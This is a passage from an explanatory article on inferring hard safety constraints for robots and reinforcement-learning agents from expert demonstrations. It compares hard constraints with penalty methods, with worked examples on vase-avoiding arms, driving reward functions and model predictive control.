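# Learning hard safety constraints from demonstrations

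## What does it mean to learn a safety constraint from demonstrations?

Learning a safety constraint from demonstrations means inferring which states a machine must stay out of from recordings of an expert doing a job safely. The machine is typically a robot arm, drone or car whose designers can specify its goal but cannot list everything it has to avoid. An algorithm looks for a restriction that would explain why the expert moved as they did in a few demonstrations, and a planner then applies that restriction to jobs the expert never performed. The subject draws on robotics, control theory and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward.

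### The planning problem

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup from a counter to a table, with a vase in between. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, here the gripper's position, the cup's tilt, and how fast each is changing. At each time step the arm applies a *control*, which is a set of motor commands. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and control. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and controls from counter to table.

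A *planner* is the program that picks the trajectory. According to Chou's 2022 University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control*, a planner needs an estimate of the state of the robot and its surroundings, a model of the dynamics, and a specification of the task. It returns a trajectory that is consistent with all three and may also optimise a preference such as speed.

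In symbols, with states $x_t$, controls $u_t$ and a trajectory $\xi$ of $T$ steps, the task is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & J(\xi)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t),\quad u_t\in\mathcal{U},\\
& x_1=x_{\text{start}},\quad x_T=x_{\text{goal}},\\
& x_t\notin\mathcal{A}\ \text{ for every } t.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $J$ is the task cost, such as time or effort, $f$ is the dynamics, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of commands the motors can carry out. The unsafe set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the gripper positions that touch the vase and the tilts that spill the drink; everything outside it is the safe set. A *feasible plan* meets every condition after "subject to", and the cost is used only to compare feasible plans. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses a slightly more general version, in which the safety condition may apply to any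 quantity computed from the states and controls.

A constraint usually increases the effort that the best plan requires, and its *Lagrange multiplier* measures how much effort would be saved per unit of loosening. Suppose the arm has to lift the cup over the vase, the effort equals the square of the lift height $h$ in metres, and the vase requires $h\ge 0.3$. The best plan lifts the cup to exactly 0.3 and takes an effort of 0.09. If the vase were one centimetre shorter, the effort would fall to 0.0841. That saves about 0.006 per centimetre, or 0.6 per metre, so the multiplier is 0.6. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, derive this interpretation for problems in which strong duality holds (the best lower bound obtainable from the multipliers equals the true optimum) and the optimal value changes smoothly with the limit. They also show that a constraint has a multiplier of zero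 if the best plan does not reach its limit. If the cup never tilts near the spilling angle, a looser tilt limit saves nothing. Likewise, an expert who never came near the limit leaves little evidence of where it is.

### Four ways to write a safety requirement

Real grippers slip and real motors are noisy, so the same plan can hit the vase on one run and miss it on another. The designer therefore has to choose what "do not hit the vase" means mathematically. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. Three of them, together with the plain penalty, cover the choices that matter for constraint learning. In the table, $v(x,u)\ge 0$ is a violation cost that is zero at safe states, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1 that gives later steps less weight.

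| Requirement | Formula | What the arm may do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint at every step | $\Pr(x_t\in\mathcal{A})=0$ for every $t$ | Never touch the vase |
| Limit on the probability of violation (chance constraint) | $\Pr(x_t\in\mathcal{A}\text{ for some }t)\le\delta$ | Touch it in at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs |
| Limit on expected total violation (soft constraint) | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t v(x_t,u_t)\right]\le d$ | Touch it, if the average total stays within the budget $d$ |
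| Penalty | minimise $\mathbb{E}\left[J(\xi)+w\sum_t v(x_t,u_t)\right]$ | Touch it whenever that saves more than the penalty costs |

The limit on expected total violation is the standard one in reinforcement learning, where it defines the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward, which acts as a negative cost. The learner looks for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the usual definition of a CMDP, which adds one or more violation costs, each with its own limit, and allows only policies whose expected discounted totals stay within all the limits. Papers still start from this definition, including *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces*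 (2026).

A CMDP constrains an average, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) makes explicit by writing the limit on the mean of the cost return. Suppose each step of contact with a vase has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.5. One policy touches the vase for a single step in half of all runs, and another touches it for 50 steps in one run out of a hundred. Both have an expected total cost of 0.5, so both are feasible, even though their worst runs are very different. Discounting loosens the limit further for late violations: with $\gamma=0.99$, contact at step 200 counts about 13 per cent as much as contact at the start.

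These formulations are related, and they differ partly in their settings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a CMDP's constraint becomes hard when the designer sets the budget to the lowest achievable violation cost, which is usually zero. Violation costs cannot be negative, so when the average is zero, good runs cannot offset a bad one. For the chance constraint, Wachi, Shen and Sui use the standard inequality that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A planner that keeps the expected number below 0.01 therefore also keeps the probability of any violation below 0.01. The converse does not hold, since an accident that has a probability of 0.01 and lasts 50 steps gives an expected number of 0.5.

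Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a cap on the total violation in every run into a limit at each step. The system tracks how much violation is still allowed, starting from the full cap. After each step it subtracts that step's violation and rescales for the discount, and no step's violation may exceed what is left. Algorithms for per-step limits are typically designed to keep the machine safe while it is still learning, whereas most algorithms for cumulative limits are designed to make it safe only once training has converged.

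A penalty uses the same violation cost as a CMDP but sets no limit on it. The designer fixes the weight $w$, and the amount of violation then depends on the rest of the problem. In the vase example, a penalty of 0.6 for each metre of missing height is just enough to make the optimal plan clear the vase. With a penalty of 0.4, the optimal plan lifts the cup only 0.2 metres, and it hits the vase ten centimetres below the rim. The smallest sufficient weight is the Lagrange multiplier, which the designer does not know in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, makes the general point that even in convex problems a fixed penalty gives a satisfactory answer only if its weight is close to the multiplier at the desired limit. In one of its examples, which trains a classifier under a limit on how many of its parameters it may use, finding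 an adequate weight took seven complete runs, while a constrained method needed one. Many CMDP algorithms also add a weighted violation cost to the objective, but they adjust the weight until the policy meets the limit.

### The inverse problem

So far the unsafe set has been an input. Constraint learning runs the problem backwards: the trajectories are the data and $\mathcal{A}$ is the unknown. Chou and colleagues define a demonstration as a trajectory that satisfies all the constraints and costs at most a factor $1+\delta$ more than the best feasible one. With demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ and their task costs $J_1,\dots,J_N$, the inverse problem is to find a set $\mathcal{A}$ such that, for every $i$,

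$$
\xi_i \text{ never enters } \mathcal{A}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
J_i(\xi_i)\le(1+\delta)\min_{\xi\ \text{feasible, avoiding}\ \mathcal{A}}J_i(\xi).
$$

The condition on entry rules out any constraint that the expert broke. By itself it is far too weak, because an empty $\mathcal{A}$, which forbids nothing, satisfies it. The condition on cost lets us infer a constraint from a detour. If the expert carried the cup the long way round, and a much shorter way met every known condition, then something on the shorter way must have been off limits.

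Even together, the two conditions do not determine a unique constraint. If a constraint forbids every state that a single demonstration did not visit, that demonstration is optimal because no competing path remains. Liu and colleagues show three different unsafe regions that explain the same expert paths equally well. A learning method therefore needs another principle for deciding what to infer. It may prefer the smallest constraint that explains the data, rank the candidates by probability, or commit only to what all the candidates have in common. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from this choice.

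Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which are older and better known than constraint learning, try to recover the objective, meaning the cost or reward that the expert seems to be optimising. They either ignore constraints or assume that the designer already has them. Constraint learning takes the objective as given and tries to recover the constraint. Chou and colleagues fix the objective because, if the forbidden region were one more cost term, an observer could not tell whether the expert swung left to avoid that region or because the left-hand route had a lower cost anyway. Treating the objective as known is a strong assumption, since people rarely state their cost functions, and some later methods relax it. Chou, for example, searches for uncertain cost parameters and constraint parameters together.

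*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) keeps the same division, starting from safe trajectories, observable rewards and unknown constraints. But its algorithm deliberately balances caution against high-reward trajectories that may contain unsafe steps. So a method can infer constraints from an expert without producing a hard constraint.

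### Why demonstrate a constraint?

Demonstrations are most useful for teaching constraints that are hard to write down, unlike a speed limit, which is just a number. Chou and colleagues call it impractical for a user to program every constraint that a robot should obey across all its jobs. Liu and colleagues point to constraints that change with circumstances and come from the expert's own experience. Their example is a car merging onto a motorway, where the safe gap between vehicles is smaller in slow, dense traffic and larger at speed or in bad weather. A good driver keeps a suitable gap without being able to give the formula. Similarly, most people can carry a full cup across a room, though very few could state the angle at which it spills.

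Demonstrations can also adapt a general model to a particular machine and place. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car may be driven on a road with a legal limit of 100 km/h and have an engine that limits its acceleration to 4 m/s². The generic model includes neither of these limits, but both shape every trajectory the car produces.

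In the 2018 formulation, the designer must still specify the task cost, the dynamics, the control limits, and the quantities on which the unknown constraint may depend. Demonstrations can then show where the constraint's boundary lies in the space of those quantities. The algorithm cannot learn a limit on the drink's temperature, for example, if nobody recorded the temperature.

*Behaviour cloning*, a seemingly simpler alternative, trains a policy to output the expert's action in each state without representing the constraint. Small errors take the machine into states that the expert did not visit, where the errors grow. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) reports a direct test on four simulated manipulation tasks, including lifting a pot and hanging a mug. The position and velocity bounds were the smallest and largest values in the training data, so every demonstration counted as safe. After training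 on those demonstrations, the robot policy models π0.5 and Fast-WAM had average step safety rates of 51 and 23 per cent under the position bounds, and 48 and 20 per cent when velocity bounds were added. Such tight bounds make the test strict, and a step outside them need not be a collision. The results are still evidence that safe demonstrations alone are not enough to produce safe behaviour.

### Where the idea came from

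Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control in 1964, which is to find what a given control law optimises for a given system. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into reinforcement learning in 2000. For many years, the unknown in this problem remained a cost or a reward.

Work on constraints began with single tasks. In 2016 Li and Berenson sampled possible robot poses around the points of one demonstration and treated places with few workable poses as constrained. That year, Mehr and colleagues inferred constraints from one trajectory while it was in progress. Other researchers fitted geometric templates, such as a surface along which a tool has to slide. The constraints these methods learned from a single trajectory were local to it, such as a vase being in the way of a particular cup on a particular route.

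Chou, Berenson and Ozay reframed the problem in 2018 as finding one constraint shared across tasks with different starts, goals and cost functions. Their method infers the unsafe set from lower-cost trajectories that the expert could have taken but did not. Scobee and Sastry objected in 2019 that this approach lacked a principled way to rank the constraints that fit the demonstrations, and proposed choosing the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended their formulation from small sets of discrete states to continuous ones, using a neural network to represent the constraint. Its title gave the reinforcement-learning branch of the field its name, usually shortened to ICRL.

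### Three claims to test

The 2018 paper opens with three claims in favor of constraints over penalties. One is that constraints are stricter. A car "absolutely must avoid collision", but a penalty only lowers the score of a plan that collides. A planner with a hard constraint will reject any plan that crosses the boundary, however well it scores otherwise. That helps only if the learned boundary is in the right place, because the planner will enforce a misplaced boundary just as strictly.

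Another claim is that a learned constraint can be reused for other tasks. Chou and colleagues give the example of an accident scene, which a car has to avoid wherever it is going. If the constraint depends on the road and not the journey, then a constraint learned from demonstrations of some journeys should also hold on others. It is harder to say whether it would hold for a vehicle with different brakes and a different turning circle.

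The remaining claim is that an explicit unsafe set is more useful to a planner than a penalty in the cost function. The planner can check whether a proposed state is in the set before the machine moves, without anyone having to decide how high a penalty is too high. But a few demonstrations leave many states unclassified, so the set's usefulness depends on how the planner treats those states.

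## Why is a hard constraint stricter than a penalty?

A hard constraint rules out every plan that violates it, while a penalty only raises such a plan's cost, so the planner may still choose it if the alternatives have higher costs. Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal through a forbidden room at a cost of 10, or go around the room at a cost of 14. If the designer adds a penalty of 3 for entering the room, the shortcut's total cost is 13 and the robot takes it. Any penalty above 4 would make the robot take the detour, and the designer picks 10 to leave a margin. On the next job, the shortcut's cost before the penalty is again 10, but the detour's is 30. With the penalty, the shortcut's total is 20, so the robot drives through the room. A hard constraint would keep it out on both jobs, however high the detour's cost.

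A planner will violate a penalized constraint whenever it gains more from the violation than it loses to the penalty. That gain differs from task to task, and the designer cannot foresee the largest one. Any finite penalty may therefore be too small to prevent a violation on some task, whereas a hard constraint will hold on all of them.

By definition, a penalty permits any violation that saves more than the penalty, but it can still prevent every violation in practice. If breaking the constraint never saves the robot more than 20 on any job, a penalty of 21 produces exactly the same routes as the constraint. The case against penalties therefore depends on whether a large enough penalty weight exists and how hard it is for a designer to find.

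### When a weighted sum gives the right answer

Machine learning designers usually penalise a quantity by adding it to the objective with a fixed weight. For a task cost $f(x)$ and a requirement $g(x)\le\varepsilon$, they pick a weight $c$ and minimise $f(x)+c\,g(x)$. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien criticise this practice in *Position*, but they begin with a case in which it works. If $f$ and $g$ are both convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips) and $c$ equals the Lagrange multiplier, the constrained solution also minimises the weighted sum.

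A constrained solution satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Under one of these conditions, the slope of $f$ plus the multiplier times the slope of $g$ equals zero, so the weighted sum has zero slope at that point. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and a convex function is at its lowest wherever its slope is zero, so the constrained solution also minimizes the weighted sum.

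Lifting a cup over the 30-centimetre vase is a convex problem of this kind, with an effort of $h^2$ and a multiplier of 0.6. The weighted sum is $h^2-0.6h$, up to a constant, and its minimum is at $h=0.3$, as required. But the weight has to be exactly right. A smaller weight leaves the cup below the rim. A weight of 1 gives a lift of 0.5 metres, which wastes effort, because the sum still rewards height above the rim.

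Without convexity, there may be no right weight at all. *Position* demonstrates this with a problem in one variable:

$$
\min_{x\in[0,\pi/2]}\ \cos x\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sin x\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1.
$$

The cost $\cos x$ falls as $x$ grows, so the best choice is the largest $x$ that the constraint allows, $x^\star=\arcsin\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ that is $\pi/6$, with a cost of about 0.87. No weight $c$ makes $\pi/6$ the minimiser of the weighted sum $\cos x+c\sin x$. The sum's second derivative is negative inside the interval, so its minimum must be at an end. The sum equals 1 at $x=0$ and $c$ at $x=\pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimiser is $\pi/2$, where $\sin x=1$ and the constraint fails. If $c$ is above 1, the minimiser is 0, which meets the constraint but has the highest cost on the interval. At $c=1$ the two ends tie.

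Setting $c$ to the multiplier gives the constrained solution the highest penalised cost on the interval. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ the multiplier is about 0.58. With that weight, the penalised cost has zero slope at the constrained solution, $\pi/6$, but that point is a maximum.

The failure comes from the shape of the trade-off between cost and constraint. As $x$ varies, the pairs $(\cos x,\sin x)$ trace a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, and minimizing a weighted sum can reach only the two ends of such a curve. The designer can't tell whether the trade-off has this shape near the limit without knowing the curve there, which means solving the constrained problem first. Route planning is rarely convex. For example, one path may pass safely to the left of a vase and another to the right, while the path halfway between them goes through it.

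Constrained methods can solve the cosine problem. *Position* uses a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight while the constraint is violated and lowers it when the constraint is met with room to spare. The method found the correct solution at every level of $\varepsilon$ tested, but only with damped updates to the weight. With plain updates, it either oscillated around the solution or stopped at an end of the interval.

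### Charging only for violations

The counterexample works because the penalty charges for $\sin x$ even when it is below the limit. A designer can instead charge only for the excess:

$$
\min_{x\in[0,\pi/2]}\ \cos x+w\max(0,\ \sin x-\varepsilon).
$$

Take $\varepsilon=0.5$ again. Between 0 and $\pi/6$ the penalty is zero, and the cost falls to 0.87 at $\pi/6$. Beyond $\pi/6$ the curve of cost plus penalty is concave, so the only other possible minimum is at the far end, where the cosine is zero and the penalty is $0.5w$. The constrained solution has the lower total when $0.5w$ exceeds 0.87, or $w>\sqrt3\approx1.73$. This is called an *exact penalty* because any finite weight above that threshold reproduces the constrained solution with no error.

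It is the best reply to the claim that penalties are inherently loose, and *Position* allows for it by explicitly exempting classical penalties that apply only to violations. The penalty in the comparison of safety requirements above also uses a violation cost that is zero at safe states, so the cosine counterexample does not apply to it.

An exact penalty still needs a large enough weight. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) use such a penalty to train policies in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that each constrained policy update has the same solutions as its penalised version if the weight is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. For non-convex problems, a weight that large is not always enough. In the cosine problem, the multiplier is 0.58 and the required weight is three times as large. With a weight between those two values, $\pi/6$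 is better than nearby points, but $\pi/2$ is better still. The multiplier measures the gain from a slight violation, and here a very large violation gains more relative to its penalty.

Smooth penalties lack this exactness. Suppose the arm's penalty is $w$ times the square of the missing height, so that the arm minimises $h^2+w\max(0,\,0.3-h)^2$. The optimal lift is $0.3w/(1+w)$, which falls short of the rim by $0.3/(1+w)$ metres. With a weight of 10, the cup passes 2.7 centimetres too low. The shortfall drops to about 3 millimetres with a weight of 100 and 0.3 millimetres with a weight of 1,000, but no finite weight brings it to zero. A squared penalty is flat at the limit, so a tiny violation adds almost no penalty, while the effort it saves is proportional to its size. The exact penalty has a kink at the limit, so even the first millimetre of violation is penalised at the full rate.

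Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that a squared penalty must grow without bound to match the constrained solution. They say the same of a logarithmic barrier, which rises towards infinity as a policy approaches the limit from the safe side. Their own algorithm estimates costs from sampled trajectories, and its worst-case approximation error grows in proportion to the penalty's weight, so the error would become uncontrollable if the weight had to go to infinity.

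Even for an exact penalty, the sufficient weight depends on the task. In the cosine problem it is $\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)}$, which is 1.1 for a limit of 0.1, 4.4 for a limit of 0.9, and 14 for a limit of 0.99. For the arm it is 0.6 with a 30-centimetre vase and 1.2 with a 60-centimetre one. If the cup were heavier and every lift took twice the effort, both weights would double, although the vase would be no easier to break. A designer who knows the range of tasks can use the largest of these weights if there is one, but an open-ended set of tasks may not have one.

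### Penalties when failure takes time

Planning adds a complication because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a robot that has driven off a shelf is undamaged until it hits the floor. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied when a penalty for failure is enough to keep a controller away from such states. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, that the rewards are bounded, and that failure happens within some fixed time $T_f$ once it has become unavoidable.

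Under those assumptions, a finite threshold always exists. With any penalty above it, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever possible and is also optimal among the safe controllers. The proof compares doomed states with states where failure is still avoidable. From a doomed state, the machine can collect only a limited amount of reward before it incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty lowers the state's value without limit. If failure is still avoidable, the machine can follow a safe route, so the state's value is at least the reward from that route, however large the penalty. Entering a doomed state is therefore never worthwhile once the penalty is high enough.

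In continuous time a sufficient threshold is

$$
p^\star=\left[R\,\tau-V_{\min}\right]e^{T_f/\tau}-R\,\tau,
$$

where $R$ is the highest rate of reward among the doomed states, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value that the best safe controller attains from any savable state, and $\tau$ is the time scale of discounting. A small $\tau$ means that the controller gives little weight to the future. The exponential appears because the penalty arrives only at the moment of failure, by which time discounting has shrunk it.

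Massiani and colleagues illustrate the formula with the robot on the shelf. Under its badly designed reward function, the robot loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end of the shelf, and gains 1 per second while it is falling. Suppose $\tau=1$ second, the shelf is one metre long and the robot moves at 0.2 metres per second. The required penalty is then 4.4 if the fall lasts one second, 39 if it lasts three seconds and 295 if it lasts five, although the danger is the same in each case.

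In a second example, a simplified satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, and the penalty needed to keep it safe depends on the task reward. When the reward is 1 at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. A reward of 1 for being near the target position at any speed raises the required penalty to 111, because the satellite can earn it while heading for a crash. A reward that discourages high speed and thruster use requires a penalty of 136. A penalty that was large enough can therefore become too small when a designer changes the task reward to speed up learning.

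For a fixed task that meets the theorem's conditions, some finite penalty is enough to make violation not worthwhile, which undermines the strongest version of the argument for constraints. However, that penalty is often hard to calculate in practice, because the formula requires the worst value among the savable states and the longest time to failure. The paper also leaves open whether the guarantee holds when a neural network represents the controller, because changing the network's estimate for doomed states can alter its estimates for safe ones.

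By the same analysis, a penalty can reproduce a ban on failure but not a soft constraint that permits failure at a certain rate. In another example, a machine can stay put or jump, and every jump ends in failure one step later. The reward for jumping and the risk budget are set so that the best permitted policy jumps with probability 0.1. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always jumps, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of jumping is equally good, so nothing makes the planner choose 0.1.

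### How hard is it to find the weight?

With an exact penalty, a designer could choose an enormous weight and ignore the threshold if the optimiser always found the true minimum. Real optimisers don't always find it, and Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives an early example of how hard it can be to choose a penalty weight. In its Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward by running in a wide circle, but the safe area is narrower than the circle. The researchers trained the robot with fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50, and compared the results with those of their constrained algorithm, which adjusts its own weight at each update. With a weight of 1, the robot maximised its reward but accumulated very large penalties for leaving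 the safe area. With a weight of 5, it avoided the penalties but never learned to earn any reward. Any usable weight would have been between 1 and 5, and the designer could not have worked out where from the task alone.

The experiment was direct evidence for adjustable weights but only indirect evidence for hard constraints. The algorithm enforces a soft constraint and guarantees only a bound on how far each update can exceed the limit. The penalty used for comparison also applied to violation below the budget, so the experiment did not test an exact penalty.

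In *Position*, one search for a penalty coefficient took seven training runs. The task was to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50 per cent of its weights. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5 per cent of the weights in use, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3 per cent. Five further runs, each with a coefficient between the closest earlier values, gave 68.1, 54.2, 39.0, 46.9 and finally 50.5 per cent, which was within the chosen tolerance of one percentage point.

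Two of the seven runs were enough to satisfy the constraint. The second run met the limit with 25.3 per cent of the weights, and its training accuracy was 99.97 per cent, the same as that of the densest network. The later runs were needed only to land close to the limit. If a designer only has to stay on the safe side of a boundary and loses little by staying well inside it, a coarse search may be enough. More runs are needed when staying well inside the boundary makes the system much worse at its task, as it does for a robot that can avoid all risk by standing still.

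Another experiment in the paper shows that kind of drawback. A simple classifier had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty coefficients from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50 and 54 per cent. The six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more, and the most accurate of those six classifiers had an accuracy of 74 per cent. The Lagrangian method used the same 20 values as step sizes for its weight. It reached the target with 15 of them and had an accuracy of 84 per cent. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might well have found a penalty coefficient that worked, and the Lagrangian method's final weight of 1.83 would be a natural place to start. But the penalty was a weighted sum, so this experiment doesn't test exact penalties either.

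Experiments with exact penalties are more favourable. Zhang and colleagues rescaled their estimates of reward and cost to have roughly the same spread on every task. A single fixed weight then gave good results across their tests, and training was stable over a wide range of weights. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) likewise found that a weight of 5 worked across different tasks, even though the largest multiplier was intractable to estimate. However, the penalty trained only the first stage of that method, and a second stage further corrected the proposed actions. With squared penalties, by contrast, small weights always lead to serious violations, and large ones tend to cause rapid oscillation and frequent violations, according to *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021).

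Putting a constraint in the problem statement does not ensure that the trained policy satisfies it, and a well-adjusted penalty may do better than a poorly solved constraint. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested twelve algorithms on nine simulated tasks with an average cost limit of 25. The 2017 constrained algorithm exceeded the limit on at least four tasks, with a cost of 33.3 on the worst. EPO, a penalty method that trains a separate network to set its penalties, stayed within the limit on eight tasks and reached 25.2 on the ninth. However, its cost was often far below the limit. On the task with the four-legged robot, its cost was 13.9 and it earned less reward than the paper's own constrained method, CSPO, which met the limit on all nine tasks.

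### What published driving rewards accept

The experiments above measure how often a policy exceeds a known limit. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates what level of risk is acceptable under a given set of weights. It reviews 19 papers on training driving policies with reinforcement learning and examines ten closely. Nine of the ten described their rewards in a way that allowed the calculation.

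Seven of nine reward functions for driving gave a higher score to a car that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. In a 2019 reward function by Min, Kim and Huh, a collision subtracted 10 points and overtaking another vehicle added 0.5, so twenty overtakes offset a crash. Another from that year, by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, also subtracted 10 points for a collision but added up to 5 for every tenth of a second at a good speed, so about a fifth of a second of driving could offset a crash.

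For the two remaining reward functions, the researchers calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Let $G$ be the total reward of a trip and $p$ the probability that a trip succeeds. The break-even point satisfies

$$
G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.
$$

If a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of success, $p$, is 0.25. Driving therefore has the higher expected reward as long as fewer than three trips in four end in a crash. Given the length of a trip, we can also calculate the distance per collision at which the two options are equal.

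A penalty that looks large can be small relative to the other terms in a reward function. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, as estimated from crash statistics. A policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver would be acceptable under the strictest one. That function penalised a collision by 1,000 times the sum of 0.5 and the square of the car's speed in metres per second, which is at least 500 points. But a parked car lost a point every second until a two-minute time limit, so staying safe was penalised too.

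These figures depend on rough estimates of trip lengths and typical performance, and the policies drove in simulation; one of the reward functions was for a racing game. Lenient penalties may also be useful during training. An untrained policy crashes often, and if the penalty for crashing is very large, the algorithm may correctly find that leaving the car parked for good scores better than driving. The robot in Ant-Circle that never earned a reward had much the same problem. Knox and colleagues reply that the training process should deal with this, by starting from a better policy or by raising the collision weight gradually to its true value. A Lagrangian method makes a related adjustment automatically.

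All eight research teams that explained how they chose their rewards said they adjusted them by trial and error until the learned behaviour was satisfactory. A policy tuned this way can look good in the tested scenarios even though the reward weights still favour a crash in others. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving research gave too little attention to reward design and to conflicts between objectives. A rule against collisions ranks a parked car above a crashed one without any weights, although a literal ban on all risk would keep a real car parked permanently.

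### Stating the requirement

None of the nine reward functions stated an acceptable crash rate, so Knox and colleagues had to work it out from the weights and facts about each simulator. *Position* argues that penalties make designers harder to hold accountable because they leave the acceptable level unstated. A constraint states that level, such as no contact with the vase or at most one violation in a thousand runs, so anyone can check whether the system meets it, and relaxing it visibly changes the specification. With a penalty, a designer can relax the requirement by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. In the paper's example, a classifier is supposed to have no fairness gap, but its designers could accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy and then report only the accuracy.

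The theorems about exact penalties do not refute this argument, because it concerns what other people can learn from a specification. It is less decisive about how to train the system. A company could publish a maximum crash rate, train its car with a penalty, and let an outside body test the car against the published rate. The accountability would come from the published rate and the test. The argument does rule out using a penalty weight as the only record of what the designer required.

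Among the objections it considers, the paper concedes the one about preferences. If a quantity should be discouraged but has no clear point at which it becomes unacceptable, a constraint draws a sharper line than the problem justifies. Avoiding hard braking is probably a passenger's preference, while avoiding a collision is a requirement. Demonstrations do not label which is which, so a learning algorithm that looks only for constraints may treat a driver's preference as a prohibition.

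Other objections are practical. A penalty leaves the designer with one objective and standard software, and moderate tuning often gives an adequate result. *Position* answers that the Lagrangian method uses almost the same software and made each run only 5.2 per cent longer in the classifier experiment and 1.6 per cent longer in the digit experiment. It adds that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as compliance. The second answer is fair for a weighted sum, but an exact penalty with a large enough weight does achieve compliance.

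Constrained problems can also be hard to solve, particularly with neural networks and noisy estimates of the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues accept this but see it as a reason to improve the solvers, since a penalised version of the problem is just as noisy and non-convex. *CSPO* shows that the difficulty is real and that solvers have improved since 2017. For a designer choosing a method today, the relevant comparison is between the policies the available algorithms actually produce.

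### Obeying a constraint and learning the right one

The remaining objection is that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. *Position* replies, correctly, that penalties have the same weakness. This also shows a limit of the comparison, because strictness concerns how faithfully a planner applies the boundary it has, not where that boundary came from.

Suppose an algorithm watches people carry cups over the 30-centimetre vase and infers that the safe height starts at 25 centimetres. A planner with this hard constraint will reject every plan below 25 centimetres and, because lifting takes effort, choose exactly 25. The cup will then hit the vase five centimetres below the rim on every run. If the algorithm infers 40 centimetres instead, the cup will clear the vase, but lifting it will take an effort of 0.16 when 0.09 would have been enough. An exact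 penalty with a large enough weight gives the same results, because it penalises crossing the same misplaced line.

The two errors need different tests. An engineer can check whether the planner's plans satisfy the learned constraint without knowing anything about the vase. But to check whether the constraint is correct, the engineer has to compare it with the vase itself or with further evidence about what is safe. In the 25-centimetre case, the planner would pass the first test on every run while the arm knocked over the vase.

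## When is a hard constraint the wrong choice?

A hard constraint can be the wrong choice even when its boundary is in the right place. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If it rounds a bend and there is a wall 30 metres ahead, every plan ends in a collision. A planner that accepts only collision-free plans will return nothing, and the car will get no instruction to brake.

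### When no plan is feasible

Control engineers know this problem from *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, measures the new state and plans again. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that an MPC controller cannot supply a command when no plan satisfies its hard constraints, so an auxiliary controller has to take over. Disturbances and errors in the model or the estimated state can all leave the controller without a valid plan.

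Better planning prevents some of these dead ends. Suppose the same car is 45 metres from a wall its sensors have detected, and its planner looks one second ahead. Holding speed breaks no constraint, because after a second the car will still be 25 metres from the wall. But the car can't stop in that distance, and after another second the planner will find no feasible plan.

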